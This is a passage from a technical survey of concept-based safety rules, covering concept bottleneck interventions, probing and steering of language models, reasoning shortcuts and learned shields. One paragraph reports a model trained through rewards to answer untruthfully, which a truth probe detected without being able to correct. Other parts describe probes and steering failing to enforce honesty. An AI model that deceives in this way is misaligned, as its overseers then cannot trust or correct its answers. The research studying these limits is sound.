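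Joint training can also make corrections useless. One x-ray model was trained with very little weight on the concepts, and replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Its label predictor had learned to use information other than the named concepts. In another comparison, a linear label predictor gained less from corrections than a small neural network did, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. This difference remains unexplained. Koh and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and task accuracy together are not enough to predict whether corrections will work.

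### Corrections that make the answer worse

On SkinCon, Shin and colleagues found that correcting the concepts increased the average error under both sequential and joint training, no matter how they chose which concepts to correct. They suspect leakage, in which the predicted concept values carry extra information about the diagnosis. Each correction probably replaced that information with a plain 0 or 1.

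A similar problem appeared in models that predict how many more cycles an aircraft engine will run before it fails. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024) used four concepts for simulated engines, each representing whether a specific component had degraded. Whenever a concept's value exceeded 0.5, a simulated inspector checked the component. If it had degraded, the researchers set the concept to 1 for the rest of the engine's life. The table shows the prediction error, in cycles, before and after these interventions.

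| Model | What the label predictor receives | Concept accuracy | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0 or 1 | 95.7% | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Fuzzy | Probabilities | 92.8% | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Hybrid | Probabilities and extra unnamed units | 92.9% | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding | Vectors | 96.2% | 6.15 | 5.96 |

The Boolean model detected faults almost as accurately as the embedding model, yet giving it true information about the engine made its predictions worse. You can't tell how long a turbine will last just from knowing that it has degraded. The fuzzy model had apparently compensated for this by letting a concept's value grow as the engine wore out. In a version with only the concept "fan degraded", the value rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 on an engine whose fan was fine and whose turbine was failing. Setting such a value to 1 confirms a fault but removes the information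 about how far it has progressed, which probably explains the larger error.

Errors in the training labels can also make a true correction harmful. Researchers often clean the bird labels by giving every image of a species the majority's values. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, so the cleaned labels list black underparts even for the few whose underparts are white. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to identify these few birds correctly only when the concept was set to black. An expert who looked at the photograph and entered "white" could therefore cause the model to misidentify the bird.

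### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

The two engine models that improved had kept extra information outside the corrected value. This information comes from the input, so it can mislead when the input is unlike the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding random specks to test images and then correcting the concepts as usual.

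In an ordinary bottleneck model, setting "pedestrian" to 1 has the same effect on a clean image as on a speckled one. Once all the concepts are correct, the label predictor receives the same values for clean and speckled images, so it is equally accurate on both. A concept embedding model instead switches to its vector for "pedestrian present", which it computes from the image. The specks distort this vector, and correcting the concept doesn't remove the distortion. Even with every concept corrected, the embedding model was much less accurate on speckled images than on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

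They propose that a corrected model should always be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. To approach this standard, their own model, MixCEM, builds each concept's vector from two parts:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(*p*)) × part computed from the image

Here *p* is the model's probability for the concept, and H(*p*) is its uncertainty in bits. At *p* = 0.99 the uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so the model uses 92% of the image-dependent part. At *p* = 0.5 the uncertainty is 1 bit, so only the fixed part remains. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain on speckled images.

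MixCEM mostly met the standard, with exceptions on two datasets that have unreliable concept labels. On the animal photographs with only 10% of the concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the embedding model's. MixCEM still depends on the network being uncertain when the input is strange, so a network that is confidently wrong in fog would keep using the misleading part. It also doesn't make the network robust before anyone makes corrections. On the bird images with a quarter of the concepts, both models identified about 74% of clean images. With specks on 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 30% and the embedding model identified 24%.

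Koh and colleagues also tested a shift in backgrounds. For training, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error was 63%, compared with 48–50% for bottleneck models, whose concepts had appeared on many backgrounds because several species share them. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used the same images and replaced a linear label predictor with a set of small decision trees that take hard concepts and indicate which ones to check for each image. Before any corrections, the trees were 48% accurate and the linear predictor 52%. After seven corrections, each covering up to three concepts, the trees matched the accuracy that the linear predictor reached after 30.

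### Writing in wrong values

Replacing a network's concept values with the correct ones is a weak test of whether it uses those concepts. If the model already gets 91% of the values right, correcting the rest changes only about one in eleven. If performance doesn't improve, the network may be ignoring the concepts, or there may just have been little to fix. Deliberately setting the values wrong removes this ambiguity. If a driving network still stops and goes correctly when every concept is wrong, the information it uses must bypass the concepts.

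Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, ran both tests on datasets of birds, animals and celebrity photographs. They compared an ordinary bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and their own model, which adds a training term that sorts the network's filters into groups that respond alike. When the concept values were correct, their model gained almost as much accuracy as the ordinary one, and the embedding model gained less on the birds. When every value was wrong, their model lost more accuracy than the embedding model on all three datasets.

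Huang and colleagues argue that the second result, the larger loss from wrong values, is the more informative. Extra capacity in the bottleneck could explain the larger gain from correct values, but it would not explain the larger loss. The loss suggests that less information bypasses the concepts in their model.

Huang and colleagues' explanation for the difference is less convincing. They attribute it to "concept integrity", a score that is high when each group of filters tracks one concept and each concept's evidence lies mostly in one group. But the ordinary model scored lower than theirs on every dataset (0.50 against 0.62 on the birds, for example) and still responded at least as strongly to correct values. They trained each model only once and describe the link as an association, not a cause.

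Shin and colleagues found a similar effect in a common practice. When a bird's wing is hidden, some researchers set all its wing concepts to 0 during an intervention, although a black tern with a hidden wing still has black wings. On images where the model had predicted every concept correctly, this practice increased the error more than sevenfold. The label predictor clearly uses these values, so an operator who doesn't know a concept's value should keep the model's prediction of it.

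An average over all concepts is too coarse for a safety rule, because a network could respond strongly to most of its concepts and still barely respond to the one that the rule changes. In the driving example, the gate only ever sets "pedestrian" to 1, and only on images where the network has detected nobody. The relevant test is therefore to set "pedestrian" to 1 on images of empty roads, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the car brakes.

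### Penalising surplus information

If corrections fail because the concept scores contain extra information, training can penalise that information. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the mutual information between the image and the concepts, while the usual training terms preserve the concepts' information about the answer. They tried two ways of computing the penalty on six kinds of concept model.

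With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups. Without it, jointly trained soft models had pronounced dips in accuracy partway through, when only some concepts had been corrected. The table gives the soft joint model's average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections. For the second row, they replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones.

| Concepts | No penalty | First version | Second version |
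|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 54.4% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Birds, 64 concepts random | 32.1% | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| Animals | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

With random concepts, the penalised models lost about 35 points and the ordinary model lost 22, which fits the idea that the penalised models depend more on their concepts. A separate measure of impurity in the concept scores fell from 4.7 to 2.0 on the bird data.

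The bird averages are lower than the accuracies in the paper's main results for the same kinds of model without any corrections (71% without the penalty and 73% with it). They would be higher if accuracy rose steadily with corrections, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figures. The penalty seems to help, but perhaps not for the reason that motivated it. Galliamov and colleagues found that the concepts of ordinary bottleneck models contained less information about the image than those of the penalised models, the opposite of what the penalty should produce. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest.

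### Detecting and steering in language models

To find a concept such as "making a threat" in a language model, researchers look for a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the model's activations, because the model has no single variable for the concept that an operator could set to 0. A probe measures how strongly the current activations follow the pattern. To steer the model, researchers add the pattern to the activations or subtract it as the model generates text. The best direction for detecting a concept with a probe is often a poor one for steering.

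An example with two activations shows why. Suppose the first rises when a text is threatening or formal, and the second rises only when it is formal. The best detector of threats subtracts the second from the first, so that formality cancels out. Steering along the detector's direction raises the first activation and lowers the second. Because the second tracks only formality, part of the change affects how formal the text is instead of how threatening it is.

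Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They computed a range of directions from one formula:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula corrects for that variation, as the detector in the example does for formality. As λ grows, *w* approaches the direction of Δμ. A harder push changes behaviour more but also disrupts unrelated text, so Sadeghi and Becker set the strength for each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

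In the main experiment, which covered both concepts in all three models, the best direction for detection was never the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and depth when the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes was 27–56% more effective than the plain difference, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

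*Decodability Is Not Causality* looked inside a single probe.

 

In that paper, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that drove the answers, so inspecting the probe's weights would not have shown which features affected the answers.

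*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a probe recovered the truth from a model's activations without error but gave no control over the model's answers. One version of the model had learned through rewards to answer "rivals" untruthfully every time. Steering it along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of the paper's small doses, though these were at most 8.6% of the activations' typical size.

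Some concepts may be hard to steer because they describe a result rather than its cause. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to make a model answer correctly by pushing it along a direction associated with correct answers. The attempts changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate. The tests were small, with 12 tasks for one of the methods.

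Changing other concepts does change what the network does. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction reliably switched the language that several families of models wrote in. The best layer for this varied between models and language pairs, and removing the direction did not completely erase the model's information about the language. An operator would therefore need to find the right layer for each model and could not assume that subtracting a direction removes a concept.

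Probes can also steer a model better if they are restricted to directions in which a change has a large effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) used this restriction and improved steering by a median of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A rule that needs both detection and repair could avoid this loss by using a separate direction for each.

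### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two directions for each feature. The encoder uses one to detect the feature in the network's activations, and the decoder uses the other to add the feature when it rebuilds them. The feature's name, however, usually comes from the texts that activate it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that such a label can name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". For example, a feature named "threats" may be active whenever a text contains a threat, but turning it up could make the model write threats, warn against them or do neither.

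*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and attributes earlier disappointing results to poor feature selection. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple steering methods. For a rule-writer, this means choosing a feature for repair by how the output changes when the feature's activation is increased, regardless of its label.

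A direction that steers well on average can still fail in the cases where it is most needed to enforce a rule. Sadeghi and Becker also steered their models towards "unknown" on trivia questions, to make them admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. They sampled five further answers to each question and called an error confident if the model repeated it at least four times, and uncertain if it did so at most twice. Steering made the models decline to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2–5 points more often on confident ones. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had given the right answer in another sample. Steering would therefore do little to enforce a rule that a model must admit what it doesn't know in the cases where the model repeats its errors most consistently.

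## Does obeying the rule show that the concepts mean what their names say?

A network can obey a rule on every input while its concepts mean something other than their names. The risk is greatest when the training images are labeled only with the correct action, "stop" or "go", so the network learns the concepts only through the driving rule (stop for a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go).

Four situations can occur: neither hazard, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. On a clear road the network has to predict "neither", because any other prediction would make the rule output "stop". In each of the other three situations it can predict any of the three hazardous combinations, since they all lead to "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments of predictions to situations fit the training data perfectly. One is the intended assignment, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

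In one of these shortcuts, the network reports every hazard only as a red light. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* considers reusing such concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance's rule might be to stop only for pedestrians.

| True situation | Network's report | Action under the ordinary rule | Action under the emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
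|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

The ordinary rule gives the right action in every row. The emergency rule sends the ambulance towards a pedestrian in the last two.

Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if the system only has to choose correct actions, under the original rule, on inputs like those in the training data. They cause problems when someone uses the concepts for anything else, as the ambulance's operator did by writing a new rule. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that isn't there. A proof that used "pedestrian" as a premise would be valid but would not be about pedestrians.

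### Why more data may not help

An ordinary recognition error lowers the network's score on the training data, so better training or more examples can correct it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training objective but does not match the true concepts. Because the score cannot improve, training does not push the network away from the shortcut. More images of the same four situations would not help either, since the count of 27 already assumes an unlimited supply of them.

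The paper also gives a formula for the count. Let *g* be a true situation, α(*g*) the network's report and β the function that turns a combination of concepts into an action. The number of perfect solutions is the number of functions α for which

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every situation *g* in the training data.

If the data cover every situation and *M* combinations lead to the same action, those combinations contribute a factor of *M*ᴹ to the number of possible assignments. For the driving rule this gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27. If the rule also required a green light before the car could go, only one of the eight combinations of three concepts would give "go", and the other seven would raise the number to 7⁷ = 823,543. The formula counts only networks that always give the same report in the same situation. A network can also mix two shortcuts, for instance by dividing its probability between "pedestrian"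 and "red light", so there are infinitely many more.

The count depends on the rule, the situations in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. The formula places no restriction on situations that never appear in the data. If no training image showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the network could output anything in that situation, and 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 assignments would fit. Nine of them would make the car drive on when it first met both hazards at once.

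Each of the four also suggests remedies. The table applies the paper's conditions to the driving rule, with all four situations in the training data.

| Addition to training | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| The network must be able to reconstruct the image from its concepts | 6 |
| A second task: the correct action in an emergency | 4 |
| Labels for "pedestrian" on every image | 4 |
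| Labels for both concepts on every image | 1 |
| Separate processing of people and traffic lights | 1 |

Reconstruction forces the network to give a different report for each situation, because it could not redraw a pedestrian from the report "red light" if it also used that report for real red lights. The network can still swap the names of the three hazardous situations, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments. The emergency task distinguishes pedestrians from red lights directly and leaves four assignments. In all four, the network reports pedestrians correctly and can be wrong only about whether the light is red while a pedestrian is present. Labels for "pedestrian" leave the same four assignments.

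With separate processing, the pedestrian detector's output depends only on the people in the scene, and the red-light detector's output only on the traffic light. If the pedestrian detector missed a lone pedestrian, nothing else could make the car stop, so the mistake would show up as a mismatch with the training label. However, someone first has to isolate the people and traffic lights in each image. Marconato and colleagues note that hand-drawn boxes are seldom available for driving scenes, and that boxes from another network contain that network's errors. Reconstruction is also difficult for real street scenes, although it works for simple images of digits.

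The rule-writer can sometimes remove shortcuts by adding to the rule. If the rule also states that red and green lights never appear together, a network that recognises green lights correctly can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. But some rules, such as the rule for adding two numbers, are already complete and can't be extended this way.

### How often training finds a shortcut

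*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested whether networks learn any of the 26 possible shortcuts. The researchers trained networks on every possible pair of handwritten digits, with only the sum as a label. They compared three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any output that violates the rule, Semantic Loss penalises violations during training, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each system, they collected 30 networks that fitted the data almost perfectly. Shortcuts were learned by 97% of the DeepProbLog networks, 83% of those trained with Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made each network process the two digits separately, none learned a shortcut.

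Separate processing failed once the data became less varied. In a second task, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. They predicted most sums correctly but recognised almost no digits. On its own, neither reconstruction, labels for two of the ten digits, nor a penalty that encourages the network to use all its concepts evenly solved the problem for any of the three systems. All three together raised the concept score above 96% for two systems but only to 47% for Semantic Loss. (The scores in these experiments are F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms and reach 100% for a perfect detector.)

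Adding a second task worked much better. On another small set of digit pairs, networks trained to predict only the sum scored 0% on the digits, while those trained to predict both the sum and the product scored at least 98%.

### Results on real driving images

BDD-OIA, the dashcam image dataset, is the most realistic test so far. In its full version, a network uses 21 concepts to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules require, for example, that the car never stops and moves forward at the same time, and that "road clear" is true exactly when there is no obstacle. The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that every output complies with the rules.

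| Training | Action score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and rules only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With the penalty for uneven use of concepts | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With concept labels and the penalty | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Concept labels only, rules added afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |

The network in the first row obeyed the rules on every image and chose actions better than any network with concept labels, but its concepts were by far the worst. For some actions, it reported the same concepts no matter which combination led to the action, much like the network that reports every hazard as a red light.

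Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. A network trained to match the labels makes concept errors that carry over into its actions, whereas a network without labels can learn concepts with the wrong meanings as long as they produce the right actions. Even with labels, a concept score of about 60% is far too low for a safety rule about pedestrians. In their later overview, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on this dataset, including concept labels, and none prevented every shortcut.

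### Checking a rule for shortcuts before training

Because shortcuts depend largely on the rule and the data, an engineer can look for them before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku. The unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs, the possible values are the concept names, and the rules are the constraints. The intended meanings are one solution, and any other solution is a shortcut. If there are no others, the rules determine what every output means.

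In their small example, four outputs A, B, C and D should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and each digit belongs to exactly one output. The only rules are

A + D = 3 and B + C = 3.

A can be any of the four digits, which fixes D. B can then be either of the two remaining digits, which fixes C. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 solutions, seven of them shortcuts.

The repair algorithm searches for a shortcut, picks an output on which it differs from the intended solution, fixes that output at its intended value and searches again. Suppose it first finds the shortcut that exchanges B and C. It fixes B = 1, which forces C = 2 and leaves two solutions, because A and D can still be either 0 and 3 or 3 and 0. It then fixes A = 0, and only the intended solution remains. Each step removes at least one shortcut, so the algorithm always finishes, though it may fix more outputs than necessary.

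A rule has a shortcut if exchanging two names in a valid solution gives another valid solution. Checking for such exchanges is a quicker test, but Takemura and colleagues show that it can miss shortcuts. Their counterexample has the structure of a traffic light that cycles from red to green to amber and back to red. Suppose the rules specify only this order. Exchanging any two names reverses the cycle and breaks the rules. But a network can move all three names one place along, so that it outputs green when the light is red, and still satisfy every rule.

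Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a fast general test is unlikely to exist. Checking a proposed shortcut is easy, but every known method of proving that there are none takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest repair from a list of candidates is NP-hard.

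A standard solver searched each of eight benchmark tasks in about half a second or less, stopping if it found 10,000 solutions. It reached that limit on BDD-OIA, but the researchers had encoded only a few made-up example scenes, and the full training data would rule out some of these shortcuts. To remove every shortcut from BDD-OIA, the repair algorithm had to fix all 21 of the task's outputs. On a similar simulated driving task, it failed to remove them all within 100 steps.

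Fixing an output takes one line in the solver. In a real network, someone has to supply images that show what the output should mean, which amounts to labelling the concept. For BDD-OIA, the logical analysis therefore implies that every concept needs labels.

Even when a rule has only one solution, training may fail to find it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained several systems on images of the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums allow three readings of the digits, and including 0 + 2 = 2 as well leaves only the correct one. With that sum included, the best system recognised 97% of the digits, but Logic Tensor Networks recognised 19% and DeepProbLog almost none.

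### Satisfying a rule by never reporting its condition

Any network that never outputs "pedestrian" satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop." In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy it without learning anything about P or Q.

With the two-way driving rule, the "stop" labels prevent this, because a network that reported no hazard would output "go". But safety rules are usually one-way. Suppose a separate branch of the network learns the actions, and training only penalises violations of "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". On images labelled "go", the network must report neither hazard. In each of the three hazardous situations, it can report any of the four combinations, including "neither", so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 assignments comply. In one of these, the network never reports a hazard, so a gate that relied on its reports would never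 block anything and would log no violations.

Takemura and Inoue reproduced this failure with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes and instead gave the network the rule that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by learning what sixes look like, or by no longer classifying upside-down images as nines.

| System | Upside-down sixes not classified as nines | Sixes recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
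|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33% | 0% | 88% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| DeepProbLog | 94% | 0% | 87% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 8% | 61% |
| DeepStochLog | 35% | 98% | 97% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 78% | 92% | 97% |

Semantic Loss satisfied the rule on every six in the test but did not recognise any of them. It was also less accurate overall than the network without the rule.

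Takemura and Inoue's remedy is a form of logic programming that a network can learn through. It rewrites the rule as a definition of a violation: there is a violation if the upside-down image is a nine and the original is not a six. Each part of this definition corresponds to a single output of the network. If the network gives the two parts truth values *a* and *b*, the degree of violation is

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

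With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, this is 0.7. Training pushes it towards zero by adjusting the outputs responsible.

Takemura and Inoue credit the close match between outputs and logical statements, which they say makes the network give a definite classification. That can't be the whole explanation, because a definite "not a nine" satisfies the rule just as well as a definite "six". NeurASP has the same close match but recognised no sixes, while the older DeepStochLog lacks it and recognised the most. They accept that the match alone is not enough. Their own method failed to classify 78% of the upside-down sixes as nines, although most of those should look like nines. When they hid the labels of the nines instead, it recognised 66% of the nines, compared with 96% for DeepStochLog. They tested the method only on digits, so its value for a rule about pedestrians is unknown.

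A rule-writer can at least watch for this failure by recording how often the rule's condition is true. If a car drives through a city all day without detecting a pedestrian, its compliance with the pedestrian rule doesn't show that its "pedestrian" concept refers to pedestrians.

### A few labelled examples per concept

Labels can tie a concept to its name, but they are expensive, so *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses only a few labelled examples per concept. It anchors each concept to a prototype, the average of the network's internal summaries of those examples. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. Among mutually exclusive concepts, the probability of concept *c* is proportional to exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance to its prototype. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from "red" and 3 from "green", the only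 options, the probability of "red" is 88%.

Training still rewards the network for satisfying the rule, but each adjustment now also depends on how close the image is to the labelled examples. Training is therefore less able to make the network classify an image that resembles the labelled pedestrians as "red light". Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling that concept on every image, if all images of each concept form their own cluster in the network's internal space.

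They compared the method with DeepProbLog alone and with DeepProbLog first trained on the labelled examples in the usual way. For the digits and the geometric shapes, they labelled one image per concept, and the usual training also used over 150 altered copies of these images. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. The table shows the concept scores.

| Task | DeepProbLog alone | Usual training on the labels first | Prototypes |
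|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums from a few pairs | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Patterns of geometric shapes | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 8% | 5% | 16% |

(The BDD-OIA scores come from a different set-up and are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

On the shapes, the labels account for nearly all of the gain, since the usual training did almost as well. On the digits, the prototypes made a large difference. On the driving images, they doubled a very low score, but results varied so much between runs that this improvement is uncertain. The prototypes did make the network use a wider range of concept combinations instead of merging many into one. Pedestrians, obstacles and traffic lights often share an image and vary greatly in appearance, so the assumption of neat clusters is much less plausible for street scenes than for single digits.

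In the shapes task, the score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none. A rule-writer therefore can't rely on labels for some concepts to determine what the others mean.

### Evidence from outside the rule

All 27 assignments for the driving rule produce the same actions and the same record of compliance, so no statistic calculated from that record can show which one a network has learned, however many miles the car drives. To find out, someone has to compare the concepts with something other than the rule, such as human labels, a second sensor or the correct actions under a different rule.

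Comparing several networks can reveal a problem without any labels. Marconato and colleagues' BEARS method trains 5 to 10 concept extractors on the same task and rewards them for differing from each other. One may classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. If they all agree on "green light" but not on "pedestrian", the rule has probably not fixed the meaning of "pedestrian", and an engineer knows which images to label first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

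An engineer cannot always repair a shortcut by renaming the concepts afterwards. Renaming works if the network has consistently swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", but not if it reports both as "red light", because its reports then do not distinguish the two.

Labeling concepts directly is the best available way to make them mean what their names say, because the labels fix each concept's meaning independently of the rule. Ordinary concept bottleneck models and GAVEL's detectors already use such labels. In theory, complete labels rule out every assignment of meanings except the intended one, but they must cover every combination of concepts, and 21 concepts that are each present or absent have about two million combinations. A sufficiently flexible network could match every label it has seen and still report the wrong concepts for a new combination.

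Labels can also be wrong. In many BDD-OIA images, annotators marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present, and networks trained on these labels learned to report them as absent. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from vision-language models can be wrong even for basic concepts. A network can also agree with correct labels for the wrong reason. For example, the bird classifiers still reported a species' usual wing colour after someone changed it in the image.

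Testing needs far fewer labels than training. A handful of images of pedestrians crossing at a green light is enough to catch the network that reports every hazard as a red light.

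## Learned and hand-written extraction compared on the same tasks

Few experiments compare a learned extractor with a hand-written one on the same task. The best settings for this comparison are games and simulated robots, where code can read from memory the values that a network has to estimate from the screen. Language-model agents also allow it, because hand-written patterns and a second model can both check the same tool call.

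### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents for nine Atari games that choose every move from named concepts. These successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies hand-written functions, such as the distance between two objects. In the third, a small neural network learns which action to take, and software converts it into a readable decision tree. A trained detector could supply the first stage, but in most of the experiments the researchers read the objects from the game's memory, so all the variables were hand-written and the agent learned only how to act on them.

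SCoBots scored about as well as agents that learn from the raw screen. But in Pong, the decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBot and an ordinary agent trained on the screen played no better than chance, although maps of the pixels behind the ordinary agent's decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new SCoBot, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

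The error here came from the learned stage, which relied on the wrong variable. Extraction introduced no errors, since the paddle's height was exact and the variable was correctly named. Hand-written concepts didn't prevent the fault, but they made it easy to find and remove.

Delfosse and colleagues imitated a real detector by hiding objects 5% of the time and shifting their positions by a few pixels at random. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. This result is encouraging for game scores but less so for a safety rule, because a real detector tends to miss the same object in consecutive frames.

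### A learned model in place of a written one

A classical shield needs a person to write a simplified model of the environment. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes latent shielding, in which the agent learns this model instead. One network compresses the agent's observations into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. Another learns to label the predicted states "safe" or "unsafe". Before each move, the shield uses these networks to simulate several short continuations. If the share that reaches an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions, and if none looks safe, it picks one at random.

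The researchers compared this with a shield that looks ahead by running the simulator's own code. In one task, the agent sees an image of a grid and must move around it while avoiding red squares. In the other, a car must drive to the edge of a cliff without going over, but its controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. The table shows the average violations for each method.

| Task | Per test episode: no shield | Learned shield | Simulator shield | During training: no shield | Learned shield | Simulator shield |
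|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Changing grids | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 158 | 92 | 80 |

On the grids, the learned shield prevented about 87% of violations after training, while the simulator shield prevented all of them. The simulator shield failed only on the car, even though its model was exact. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so the car can already be going too fast to stop when the cliff comes within that range. A stuck control can also cancel the braking.

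The learned shield loses the formal guarantee because it checks actions against a model that the agent has learned, and nobody has proved that this model matches the environment. Either the predicted state or its label can be wrong. The agent also has to break the rule during training to learn what a violation is, which would be unacceptable for a real car. The method still needs some hand-written code, because the simulator has to report each violation during training.

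In exchange, the agent with the learned shield earned more reward on the grids than the agent with the simulator shield (8,084 against 1,938 on the changing grids). He and colleagues suggest that an agent that never enters a red square has trouble representing one in its world model.

### A learned detector with a proved controller

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, kept the hand-written model and learned only the positions of the dangerous objects. They trained a detector for each task on images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background in many places and orientations. A gate checks every proposed action against a rule that a theorem prover has verified, and replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. The agent learns from the whole image, so nobody has to label objects that matter only for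 the reward.

In their simplest example, a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle. The gate allows an acceleration *a* if

2*B*(*d* − ε) > *v*² + (*a* + *B*)(*aT*² + 2*Tv*)

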